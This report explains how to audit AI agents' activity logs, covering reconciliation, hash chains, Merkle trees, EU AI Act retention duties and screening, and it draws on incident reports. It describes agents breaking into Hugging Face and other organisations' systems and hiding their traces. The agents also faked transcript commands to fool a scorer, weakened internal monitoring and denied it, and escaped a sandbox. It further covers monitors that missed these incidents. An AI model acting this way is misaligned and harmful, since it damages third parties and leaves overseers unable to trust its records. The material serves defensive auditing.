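Records of other activity had been erased or were inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible to rule out access to sensitive data" from public information alone. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, relaying a Financial Times report, adds that the agents had used private accounts on the scanning service. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric, thought they might have done so deliberately to cover their tracks, but the company could not establish whether this was the reason or whether they had turned to these tools because of the limits of a test.

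The investigators often found only attempts or visits to public pages, and the list of sites includes private organisations. Some headlines therefore overstate the finding, such as Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI χάκαραν 55 κυβερνητικές ιστοσελίδες* ("OpenAI's AI agents hacked 55 government websites"). OpenAI described most of the activity as routine research. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose site was on the list, said that the agents had accessed no private information there. It remains unclear what happened on the other sites, because the lack of a public record is consistent with either a harmless visit or a serious one.

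The missing evidence may still exist elsewhere. Newsbeast reports that Zainab Ali Majid, another co-founder, pointed to OpenAI's logs of its agents' reasoning and to the affected sites' records of what visitors downloaded. A site's log can show which data the server returned, but if an agent used an outside service to open the page, the log may contain that service's network address and nothing that points to OpenAI. Investigators can use OpenAI's logs to see which data entered a model's context, but only if they can find the right run. To establish what an agent took from a particular site, someone has to compare the two records. Majid warned that OpenAI's delay in informing the sites could make a full investigation harder.

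## Whether the record is complete, unaltered and kept long enough

An investigator who compares OpenAI's logs with those of an affected website needs both records to be complete, unaltered and still in existence. A record can fail on any one of these points. The audit trail of the customer merge might lack two deletions, contain every action but with a falsified reason, or be complete and accurate but erased by a cleanup job a week before the first customer complains.

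### Why no log can prove its own completeness

Suppose the merging agent's log contains 60 emails and the company claims that the agent sent no others. If the agent had sent a 61st email and its software didn't record it, the log would be the same as if the claim were true. Someone who has only the log therefore can't tell whether the claim is true.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) turns this argument into a proof. The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it write their own records and may omit actions, while an independent party, such as a mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. A rule for judging claims is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. If two histories produce the same records but the claim is true in only one, a sound rule must return "undecidable", because any other verdict would be wrong in one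 of the histories. Signing the log doesn't help, because omitting an entry doesn't change the others.

A claim such as "a person approves every external email" is easier to refute than to support. One email without an approval refutes it, provided the log of approvals is complete. To support it, the company needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email.

An entry can also be too incomplete to be useful, so *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures separately whether an action appears in the record and whether enough fields survive to reconstruct it. A trace recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave out the customer numbers, would score well for coverage and badly for content.

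### Comparing the gateway with the target systems

To find missing entries, staff need a second record from someone else's software. In a teaching example from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that nobody logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the records reveals the mismatch, but to explain it, staff need another detail, such as which program sent the fourth email.

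Accountants call this kind of comparison a reconciliation. For example, if all the merging agent's calls should pass through a gateway, staff can match each gateway entry to a change in the database or a message in the email service.

| Action | Gateway | Target system | In both | Gateway only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletions | 58 | 60 | 58 | 0 | 2 |
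| Emails | 62 | 60 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 180 | 178 | 2 | 2 |

The totals agree, but matching the individual entries reveals four discrepancies. The two extra email calls are probably harmless, because the agent may have repeated them after a timeout and the email service recognised the repeats. The two extra deletions are more worrying because they reached the database without passing through the gateway. The agent may have run a script that connected to the database directly, or an employee may have used the agent's login.

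The gateway recorded 178 of the 180 changes (98.9%). *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a system for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, plans to measure completeness in much the same way while deliberately restarting the system's components. Its target is 100%, and it treats any gap as a defect. That is the right standard for an audit trail, because the 98.9% figure doesn't show whether the two missing changes matter.

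Staff can match entries reliably only if both systems record a common identifier. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that used agents in its customer identity checks. Its tool logs were good enough for debugging but lacked the case number, so auditors who started from a rejected application could not reliably find the tool calls behind the decision. The institution then required the case number on every call, and internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of calls from that number alone.

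Reconciliation can't find an action missing from both records. The best second record is therefore one the agent can't bypass, such as the database's own change log for deletions or the log of a mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass through.

### Missing entries in real agents' records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harnesses of coding agents. A harness is the software that runs an agent's tools, and it usually also writes the record of the run. They examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. A language model made these assessments, and a model from another vendor also found no such record.

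The experiments compared the harness's record with a second one built outside the harness, which contained every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. Anything that appeared only in the outside record had been omitted by the harness, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been made up or changed later.

The comparison exposed a fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved records that lacked tool calls the model had made. For example, when the model called several tools at once, SWE-agent rejected the calls and returned an instruction to call only one, but it left this exchange out of the record, which still looked complete. Of the 365 records in the study that nobody had altered, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from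 SWE-agent.

Dai and colleagues also deliberately altered 66 records after settling their comparison rules. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, it reported no invented text, only SWE-agent's missing calls. Careful reading worked much less well. On a different set of records, the best language model flagged 49% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Human volunteers, judging by majority vote, flagged 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Each task lasted at most seven minutes, so these rates may not hold for an agent that works all day.

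Loose matching rules can also let false entries through. When the researchers gave a language model the rules and asked it to add false entries, it succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the same record. A stricter rule, under which each genuine entry can match only once, stopped this. The customer merge needs the same rule, so that one entry in the database doesn't count as the match for two deletions in the gateway.

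### Hash chains: detecting later changes

Someone may change an entry after it is recorded. A hash function helps detect this by turning data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash. For a strong function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, software computes each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

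*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, *h*₀.

With a toy function, readers can check an example by hand. Let *H* be the remainder after division by 97, and let *h*₀ be 50. The three entries for the Keller case have the codes 11, 22 and 33.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
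|---|---|---|
| 11: merge the two records | 5011 mod 97 | 64 |
| 22: delete C-1873 | 6422 mod 97 | 20 |
| 33: email the customer | 2033 mod 97 | 93 |

If someone changes the deletion's code from 22 to 25, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 23, but the log contains 20. Changing the 20 to 23 as well makes the email's hash wrong, because 2333 mod 97 is 5, not 93. Removing the deletion's entry is also detectable, because the email would then follow the merge and its hash would have to be 31. Inserting an entry or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

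Removing entries from the end doesn't break the chain. If someone removes the email entry, the merge and the deletion still have the correct hashes, 64 and 20, and nothing in the file shows that a third entry existed. Anyone who controls the whole file can also change the deletion and recompute the hashes from that entry on, which gives a false but consistent chain ending in 5.

In both cases, the company can detect the change only if it has stored the latest hash, 93, somewhere the culprit can't alter it, such as with an auditor, in storage that can't be overwritten, or with an outside timestamping service. Engineers call this anchoring. The company has to repeat it regularly, because anyone who controls the file can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor undetected.

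Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) confirmed the weakness at the end of the chain in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions, but not at the last entry.

Including a secret key in the calculation adds protection. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a chain built with a key exposed all 500 alterations in a test, including forged hashes, because the forger didn't have the key. But whoever has the key can still rewrite the whole chain. In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey reduced this risk by having the machine derive a new key after each entry and destroy the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon can forge entries from then on, but can't rewrite the morning's entries unnoticed. According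 to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), the drawbacks are that the keys need careful management and an auditor has to check the entries in sequence.

### Merkle trees: checking one entry without the rest

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check a single entry quickly. Software first hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries and *a*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ), the root is:

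root = *H*(*H*(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂) ‖ *H*(*a*₃ ‖ *a*₄))

To prove that the log contains *e*₃, the company gives the auditor that entry and two hashes, *a*₄ and *H*(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂). The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the root the company lodged earlier. He never sees the other three entries, which is useful when they concern other customers.

The number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. For the 180 changes in the customer merge, a proof needs at most eight. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described an efficient form of these trees for logs in 2009. *Right to History* (2026) reports their result that a proof for a log of 80 million events is only 3 kilobytes. Crosby and Wallach's trees also allow a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of a log still contains the older version unchanged. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies the method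 to agents by sealing the record of a whole run, adding an outside timestamp and entering the record in a Merkle tree.

### What the protection costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much time and storage these protections add to an agent's log. Plain logging took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. With the hash chain, the Merkle tree and a signed anchor for every 100 events, it took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, plus about 30 milliseconds whenever the recorder sealed a batch. The 180 changes in the customer merge would therefore need about 92 kilobytes and well under a second. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports 22 microseconds per event for a simpler chain, and 1.2 seconds to check 100,000 events. Both systems ran mainly on artificial workloads, but a single call to a language model takes so much longer that even much slower logging would hardly matter.

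Anchoring can cost more, depending on where a company does it. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish each root on a public blockchain. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, they estimate a cost of $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates use measured computing work and assumed fees. At that batch size and one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to alter an entry before the next anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral third party. They consider a hash chain and storage that prevents overwriting sufficient for an internal audit, so the company in the customer merge wouldn't need a blockchain.

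Neither system protects against an entry that was false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and making aider's software falsify the record as it wrote it. The software omitted a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, while the outside record exposed the falsification every time. A company should use a hash chain because it costs little, but a second, outside record is more valuable.

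### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write its own record can leave out or invent entries, and one that can switch recording off can act without being recorded. An agent might also destroy records without any plan to deceive, for example by deleting old log files when told to free up disk space. An agent that follows a hidden instruction might delete them because an attacker wants the evidence gone. OpenAI said in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened internal monitoring during ordinary coding work and that one had wrongly denied it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

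An agent's final report is no substitute for an independent record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such reports with the logs of the same sessions. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported uploading its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no upload.

The recorder should therefore run as a separate program under its own account. The agent's account may send it entries but must not be able to change or delete them or alter the recorder's settings. The agent must also be unable to bypass the recorder. In 84 of their runs, Dai and colleagues gave the agent a network connection whose only exit was the recording software, and no attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded.

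Recording effects as well as messages also helps. In another experiment, the harness was set up to change a failed test result into a pass before it reached the model or the record. The recorded messages then contained the false result, but the outside record also included the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

An administrator who controls both records could still falsify them together. A copy outside the company guards against this. The researchers retrieved the model supplier's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own record exactly.

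A company must also decide what happens when the recorder fails. Letting the agent continue leaves a gap in the record, but stopping it halts the work. The agent should wait until the recorder works again before it deletes anything, sends an email or opens sensitive data, because those are the actions someone is most likely to investigate. It can continue with harmless work, such as reading public documentation. The recorder should also send a regular signal to a separate system, which raises an alarm if the signal stops.

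### The EU's logging duties after the delay

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Zhao points out that whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it. An agent that only merges duplicate customer records would probably not be high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
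|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name | The system must allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system in its work | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Six months is a minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period. The words "under its control" matter for agents that run on a supplier's computers, because the supplier and the customer may each have only part of the record. The customer should settle in its contract how to obtain the rest.

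None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The original date was 2 August 2026.
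- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market before these dates generally have to comply only once their design changes significantly.

A company could meet the six-month minimum with a poor log. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated checks against the Act, tests retention by comparing the company's stated period with six months. It needs separate checks for missing events, missing fields and logs that don't identify the system's version. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 also doesn't require a tamper-evident log.

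The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 should provide more detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. It is close to publication. Zhao cites a copy of ISO's project record from 12 September 2026 that shows it had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August, and an undated ISO page lists it as "under publication". iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version, less than six months before the first of the new deadlines. A separate European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September 2026.

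Six months may also be too short for the company's own needs. If the customer merge took place on 1 October 2026 and the company erased its logs after six months, it would have no record of the merge when a customer complained in May 2027. Retention periods have to match across systems. If the gateway's log lasts 180 days and the database's change log lasts 30, staff can reconcile only the last 30 days. A longer period increases the cost of storing and searching the logs.

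Investigators should not treat a gap in a record as proof of wrongdoing. In Zhao's teaching example, a company loses an hour of its approval log while moving its data to new storage, and one email from that hour has no approval on file. The correct finding is that nobody can determine whether a person approved the email, and that the company failed to preserve its log.

### Customers' secrets and employees' habits

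The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and to keep it no longer than necessary. The company can still keep an audit trail, but it has to justify what it puts in one. It can easily justify keeping the contents of the 60 deleted records for a while, because it needs them to repair mistakes. Keeping a full copy of all 2,000 records the agent read is harder to justify.

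The log can also accumulate secrets, because a tool call may contain a password, an access key or a customer's bank details. The log holds such data from many systems in one place, so an intruder who can read it may not need to break into those systems.

Hash chains make it harder to delete personal data, because removing an entry breaks the chain just as tampering does. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only a hash of each event's content in the chain and store the encrypted content elsewhere, so a company can permanently erase the content by destroying its key. But each event's key is derived from a key for its whole batch, so the company must also destroy the batch key and find another way to protect the events it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, because the remaining details, such as the time and the tool's name, may still identify a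 person.

Researchers disagree about whether to store the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and a supplier's contract may forbid storing it. A company that keeps the reasoning to guide investigators can still erase it sooner than the list of actions.

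Employees also have reason to worry, because a log that links every run to Anna shows when she works, how often she asks an agent for help and which mistakes she makes. A company that installed the log to monitor its agents could also use it to rate its staff. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but many agents fall outside that category. To protect employees, a company can replace names with codes in everyday displays, reveal a name only during an investigation, and record each time someone does so. These measures also benefit the company, because employees who feel watched may switch to agents that don't appear in the inventory.

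### What hashing, redaction and restricted access cost an investigation

Each way of protecting the log makes it less useful to the people who later use it. An investigator might, for example, want to know which addresses the Kellers' email contained.

| Protection | What the log retains | Cost to the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | A hash of each address | She can confirm an address she already suspects but can't discover an unknown one |
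| Redaction | A note that the email contained addresses | She can neither discover nor confirm them |
| Restricted access | The full text, encrypted | She has to wait for permission |

Hashing works well if the original still exists elsewhere. The investigator can hash "80 Station Road" and compare the result with the log. Nakrani uses this method to prove which version of a document an AI system used without copying the document into the log. But the text has to match exactly, so "80 Station Rd" would produce a different hash. Hashing is also weak protection for short data. A thief with a fast computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers and look for a match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this unless the thief also has the key.

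Redaction gives the strongest protection, since nobody can steal data that the log doesn't contain. It is also irreversible, so if the software had redacted the contents of C-1873 before the agent deleted that record, the company could not restore it from the log.

Restricting access to the record preserves more evidence than the other options, but it also leaves more data that could be stolen. Giving each event its own key reduces this risk. With the method of Bindschaedler and colleagues, an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 receives keys for those three and can't open the rest. This protection fails if someone obtains the key for the whole batch, for example through a court order.

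A company can use a different method for each type of data. It should redact passwords and access keys before they reach the log, because an investigator only needs to know which key the agent used. It can hash long documents if the system of record keeps the originals for at least as long as the log. It should encrypt the deleted customer records and the text of the 60 emails, and restrict access to them, because staff need both in full to correct the merge.

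## Finding the mistakes in a very large record

A company can keep a complete, well-protected record for months without knowing that it contains evidence of a mistake. The audit trail of the customer merge shows the Keller mistake, for example, but nobody has a reason to open an entry marked as successful.

Fortune (2026) describes a public log of this kind. A statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded tens of thousands of requests from agents for a single campus news page. The requests contained one person's access key and the agents' queries for FBI crime data. Anyone could read these odd requests, but a visitor had to know about the agents to understand them. Kenneth DeGraff, the developer who traced the exposed keys, connected the requests to the agents.

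### From millions of entries to a few

Investigators usually narrow down a large record in three stages. Software first searches for fixed patterns, such as a deletion or a connection to an unknown address. A language model then reads the results and judges which look wrong, and people read whatever remains. Each later stage costs more per entry and receives only what the previous stage passed on, so it cannot catch a mistake that was already filtered out.

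Suppose the company suspects that some of the 60 merges were wrong. Its rule selects pairs whose telephone number also appears in a third customer's record, because such a number may belong to a switchboard. The rule returns nine pairs, four of which are wrong, including the Kellers. It misses a fifth wrong pair, a father and son with the same name, because no other customer uses their family's number. A language model then reads the agent's reasons for the nine merges and clears four of them. One of those four is wrong, but the agent had given a plausible reason, that the customer had moved house. An employee telephones the customers in the remaining five pairs and confirms that three of the pairs are wrong, so the company finds three of the five mistakes. It should have checked all 60 pairs by hand, but it couldn't do that with a million.

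A rule gives the same result every time and takes almost no computing power to run, but it finds only what someone anticipated, and it ignores context. For example, during the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents sent commands that could have destroyed cloud resources. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that every such command included a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. A search for destructive commands would have returned all of them, although none destroyed anything.

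A language model can take such a setting into account, but it can also accept a bad explanation. People can check facts outside the record, as the employee did by telephone, but they are slow. In the incidents Anthropic found in its own tests, each run contained about 10 to 34 hours of agent work.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began looking through its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. In these tests, a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents involving six runs. Claude had been told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up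 had left the connection open, and Claude got into the systems of three real organisations.

The earliest of those runs dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledges that it and the partner that built the tests could have more thoroughly reviewed the network logs or the transcripts, which record each run, including the model's written reasoning.

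The speed of this review made it less thorough. In its September follow-up, Anthropic explains that the first scan relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, and missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January.

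The search missed the fourth incident because nobody had screened those transcripts, so a better screen would not have caught it. Staff therefore need an independent list of what a search should cover before they begin. They can compare the runs they reviewed with the runs the test system started, much as they would reconcile a gateway's log with a database.

Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts, many more than the first. These included all transcripts from the team that runs these security tests, as well as many other evaluations, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. Anthropic first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

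This is good evidence against another incident with obvious signs of internet access, but weaker evidence against one that a reviewing model would excuse. For example, in the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because they concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was taking place.

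Anthropic also gave other copies of Mythos 5 the results of single tool calls from the incident, without the preceding text. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. A company could screen its records in the same way, by having one model read only the agent's actions and their results. That model would miss useful information about the agent's purpose, so it should supplement a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning.

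Even after finding the right transcripts, people can misread them. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The company also concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

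### Why rare mistakes produce so many false alarms

Six of the 141,006 runs were incident runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At such a low rate, even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. A screen that flagged all six, and mistakenly flagged 1% of the 141,000 harmless runs, would raise 1,410 false alarms, so only one alarm in 236 would be real.

In general, let *p* be the share of runs that contain an incident, *s* the share of those that the screen catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is:

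*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. Raising *s* from 90% to 100% hardly changes the number of alarms, while cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% removes nearly 1,270 of them.

A second screen can reduce the reading much more. The table assumes that this screen also catches every incident run, wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs it receives, and makes its mistakes independently of the first screen. The last column assumes 30 minutes of reading per run.

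| | Runs left to read | Incident runs among them | Share that are real | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% | 70,503 hours |
| One screen | 1,416 | 6 | 0.4% | 708 hours |
| Two screens | About 20 | 6 | 30% | About 10 hours |

In practice, two screens rarely make independent mistakes. If the name of a real company triggers both, the second might repeat 30% of the first one's false alarms, which would leave 423 false alarms instead of 14. Two models from the same developer, given the same transcript and similar instructions, are therefore a poor choice.

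The second screen can also discard real incidents. Suppose each screen catches 90% of incident runs, again independently. One of Anthropic's three incidents involved four runs, so at least one of those runs would almost certainly reach a reader. The other two incidents had one run each. With one screen, the chance of finding all three incidents is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With two screens, each of those two runs has an 81% chance of reaching a reader, and the chance of finding all three incidents falls to about 66%.

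A company that worries more about missed incidents can instead read every run that either screen flags. This raises the chance of finding all three to about 98%, but it also raises the number of false alarms to about 2,800. The extra reading is probably worth it for a possible leak of medical records, but it isn't for duplicate newsletters.

The same arithmetic matters even more for the 481 million transcripts. If Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.2 million that reached it, people would have had 92,000 transcripts to read. The second stage of a search this large needs a false-alarm rate far below 1%, and a model that rejects so many transcripts has more chances to reject one it should have flagged.

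Reading a random sample of the rejected runs is a poor way to find rare incidents. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of six incident runs, staff would have to read about 55,000 of the 141,006. Random samples are better at catching common mistakes. If the agent got 5 of every 60 merges wrong, a random sample of 50 merges from a much larger job would have a 99% chance of containing at least one mistake.

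For rare incidents, staff can mix test transcripts with known faults into the ones being screened and count how many reach a reader. If the screen fails to pass on 10 of 50, it has a problem. Even if all 50 reach a reader, the company has learned only that the screen works on mistakes like those in the test transcripts.

### The Hugging Face intrusion from the victim's side

The July break-in left records at two companies, and at first neither company could fully explain them. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone got onto the internet and shared what they found. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

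Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a language model sorted the company's security signals into suspicious and routine ones, and a combination of signals revealed the intruders. Staff then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

The commercial models that staff tried first refused to analyse the log because it was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company. Any organisation that plans to investigate with a language model should check beforehand that the model will accept real attack commands.

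*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Staff grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters. Much of the evidence came from an outside machine that the agents had been using. Staff recovered some of the agents' logs from it while they were stopping the intrusion, and matched the entries to the platform's own logs. The total therefore counts only the actions that staff could recover.

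Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune. A search limited to successful actions would have missed most of the evidence, including the repeated attempts that distinguish an intruder from an employee who mistypes a command.

Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents had done on its systems but couldn't identify who was behind them. On 16 July it still didn't know which language model the agents used.

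### The same intrusion from OpenAI's side

OpenAI had far better evidence about the agents, but it took longer to recognise what had happened. OpenAI's technical report of August lists several earlier signs:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
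- **5 July.** After an outage, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. Staff took the store offline and closed the gaps they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- **19 July.** A third alert, about unusual activity by internal accounts, started the investigation that uncovered the rest.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. Some people at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know what it meant. A unified view could have shown the three earlier observations together, but it would have helped only if the team in May had recorded what it saw and someone had been responsible for checking whether the observations were related.

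The two companies connected their cases when their records matched. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

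### METR's independent report

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers mainly 7 to 13 July. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

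Three people couldn't read that much text in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. When their automatic classifier confused attempts to trick the test's scorer with attempts to tamper with logs, they merged the two categories instead of reporting figures they didn't trust. They also took a random sample of 30 of the agents they were studying and found that nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. With a sample that small, the share among all the agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

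They also mistook "PHASEONE", a word that occurred throughout the messages, for a stage in a joint project, until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A screening model given the same messages without further explanation could easily make the same mistake, and would then repeat it across thousands of entries.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. According to METR, the agents had already found a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR's account is probably closer to the truth, because its investigators could read the messages in which the agents discussed this problem.

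| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Its own platform logs and some recovered agent logs | Transcripts, internal security logs and files from an outside account | Messages and transcripts supplied by OpenAI |
| What they showed best | The agents' actions on Hugging Face's systems | Which models took part and how they got out | How the agents cooperated and what reasons they gave |
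| Main gap | The identity of the agents | The link to Hugging Face, until the two companies compared records | Activity missing from the supplied data |

METR depended on OpenAI for its evidence, which lacked a small part of the relevant activity. After METR criticised the first sets of transcripts as incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that the removals were not important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

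The transcripts were not fully reliable either. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read them, so they developed a way to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such substitutions, all of them small. Investigators can catch these by comparing the transcript with a record from the machine that ran the command.

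### OpenAI's review of its older runs

OpenAI also reviewed its past training and test runs to see where the behaviour had come from. It used language-model monitors to examine the reasoning, actions and final answers in millions of runs. It had adjusted these monitors to catch more of the kinds of behaviour staff had learned about from the July incident.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that two kinds of misconduct became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the incident's main model. Agents searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment, and they exchanged data through channels they weren't supposed to use. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the testing interface and copied the original.

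A reviewer who judges one transcript at a time may dismiss an agent's probing as a minor fault. Staff can see that probing has risen over months only if they count it across many runs. The message board is similarly easy to miss, because a single transcript may show little more than an agent leaving a note. A screening model should therefore record minor faults as well as raise alarms about major ones, and staff should check how the counts change.

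The review also suggests where to look first. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the total, but 93% of the ones the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The main participants were also agents that used an unusually large amount of reasoning. With little effort, a company can start by reading its own agents' runs that took far longer than usual, or in which the agent couldn't complete its task by permitted means. It would miss the incorrect customer merges this way, because the agent had no difficulty with them.

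### Finding the step that went wrong

After finding a bad run, people need to know which step caused it. In the Keller case, the deletion and the email did the damage, but the mistake came earlier, when the agent relied on the shared telephone number. If staff changed only the email tool, the agent would make the same wrong merge on the next run.

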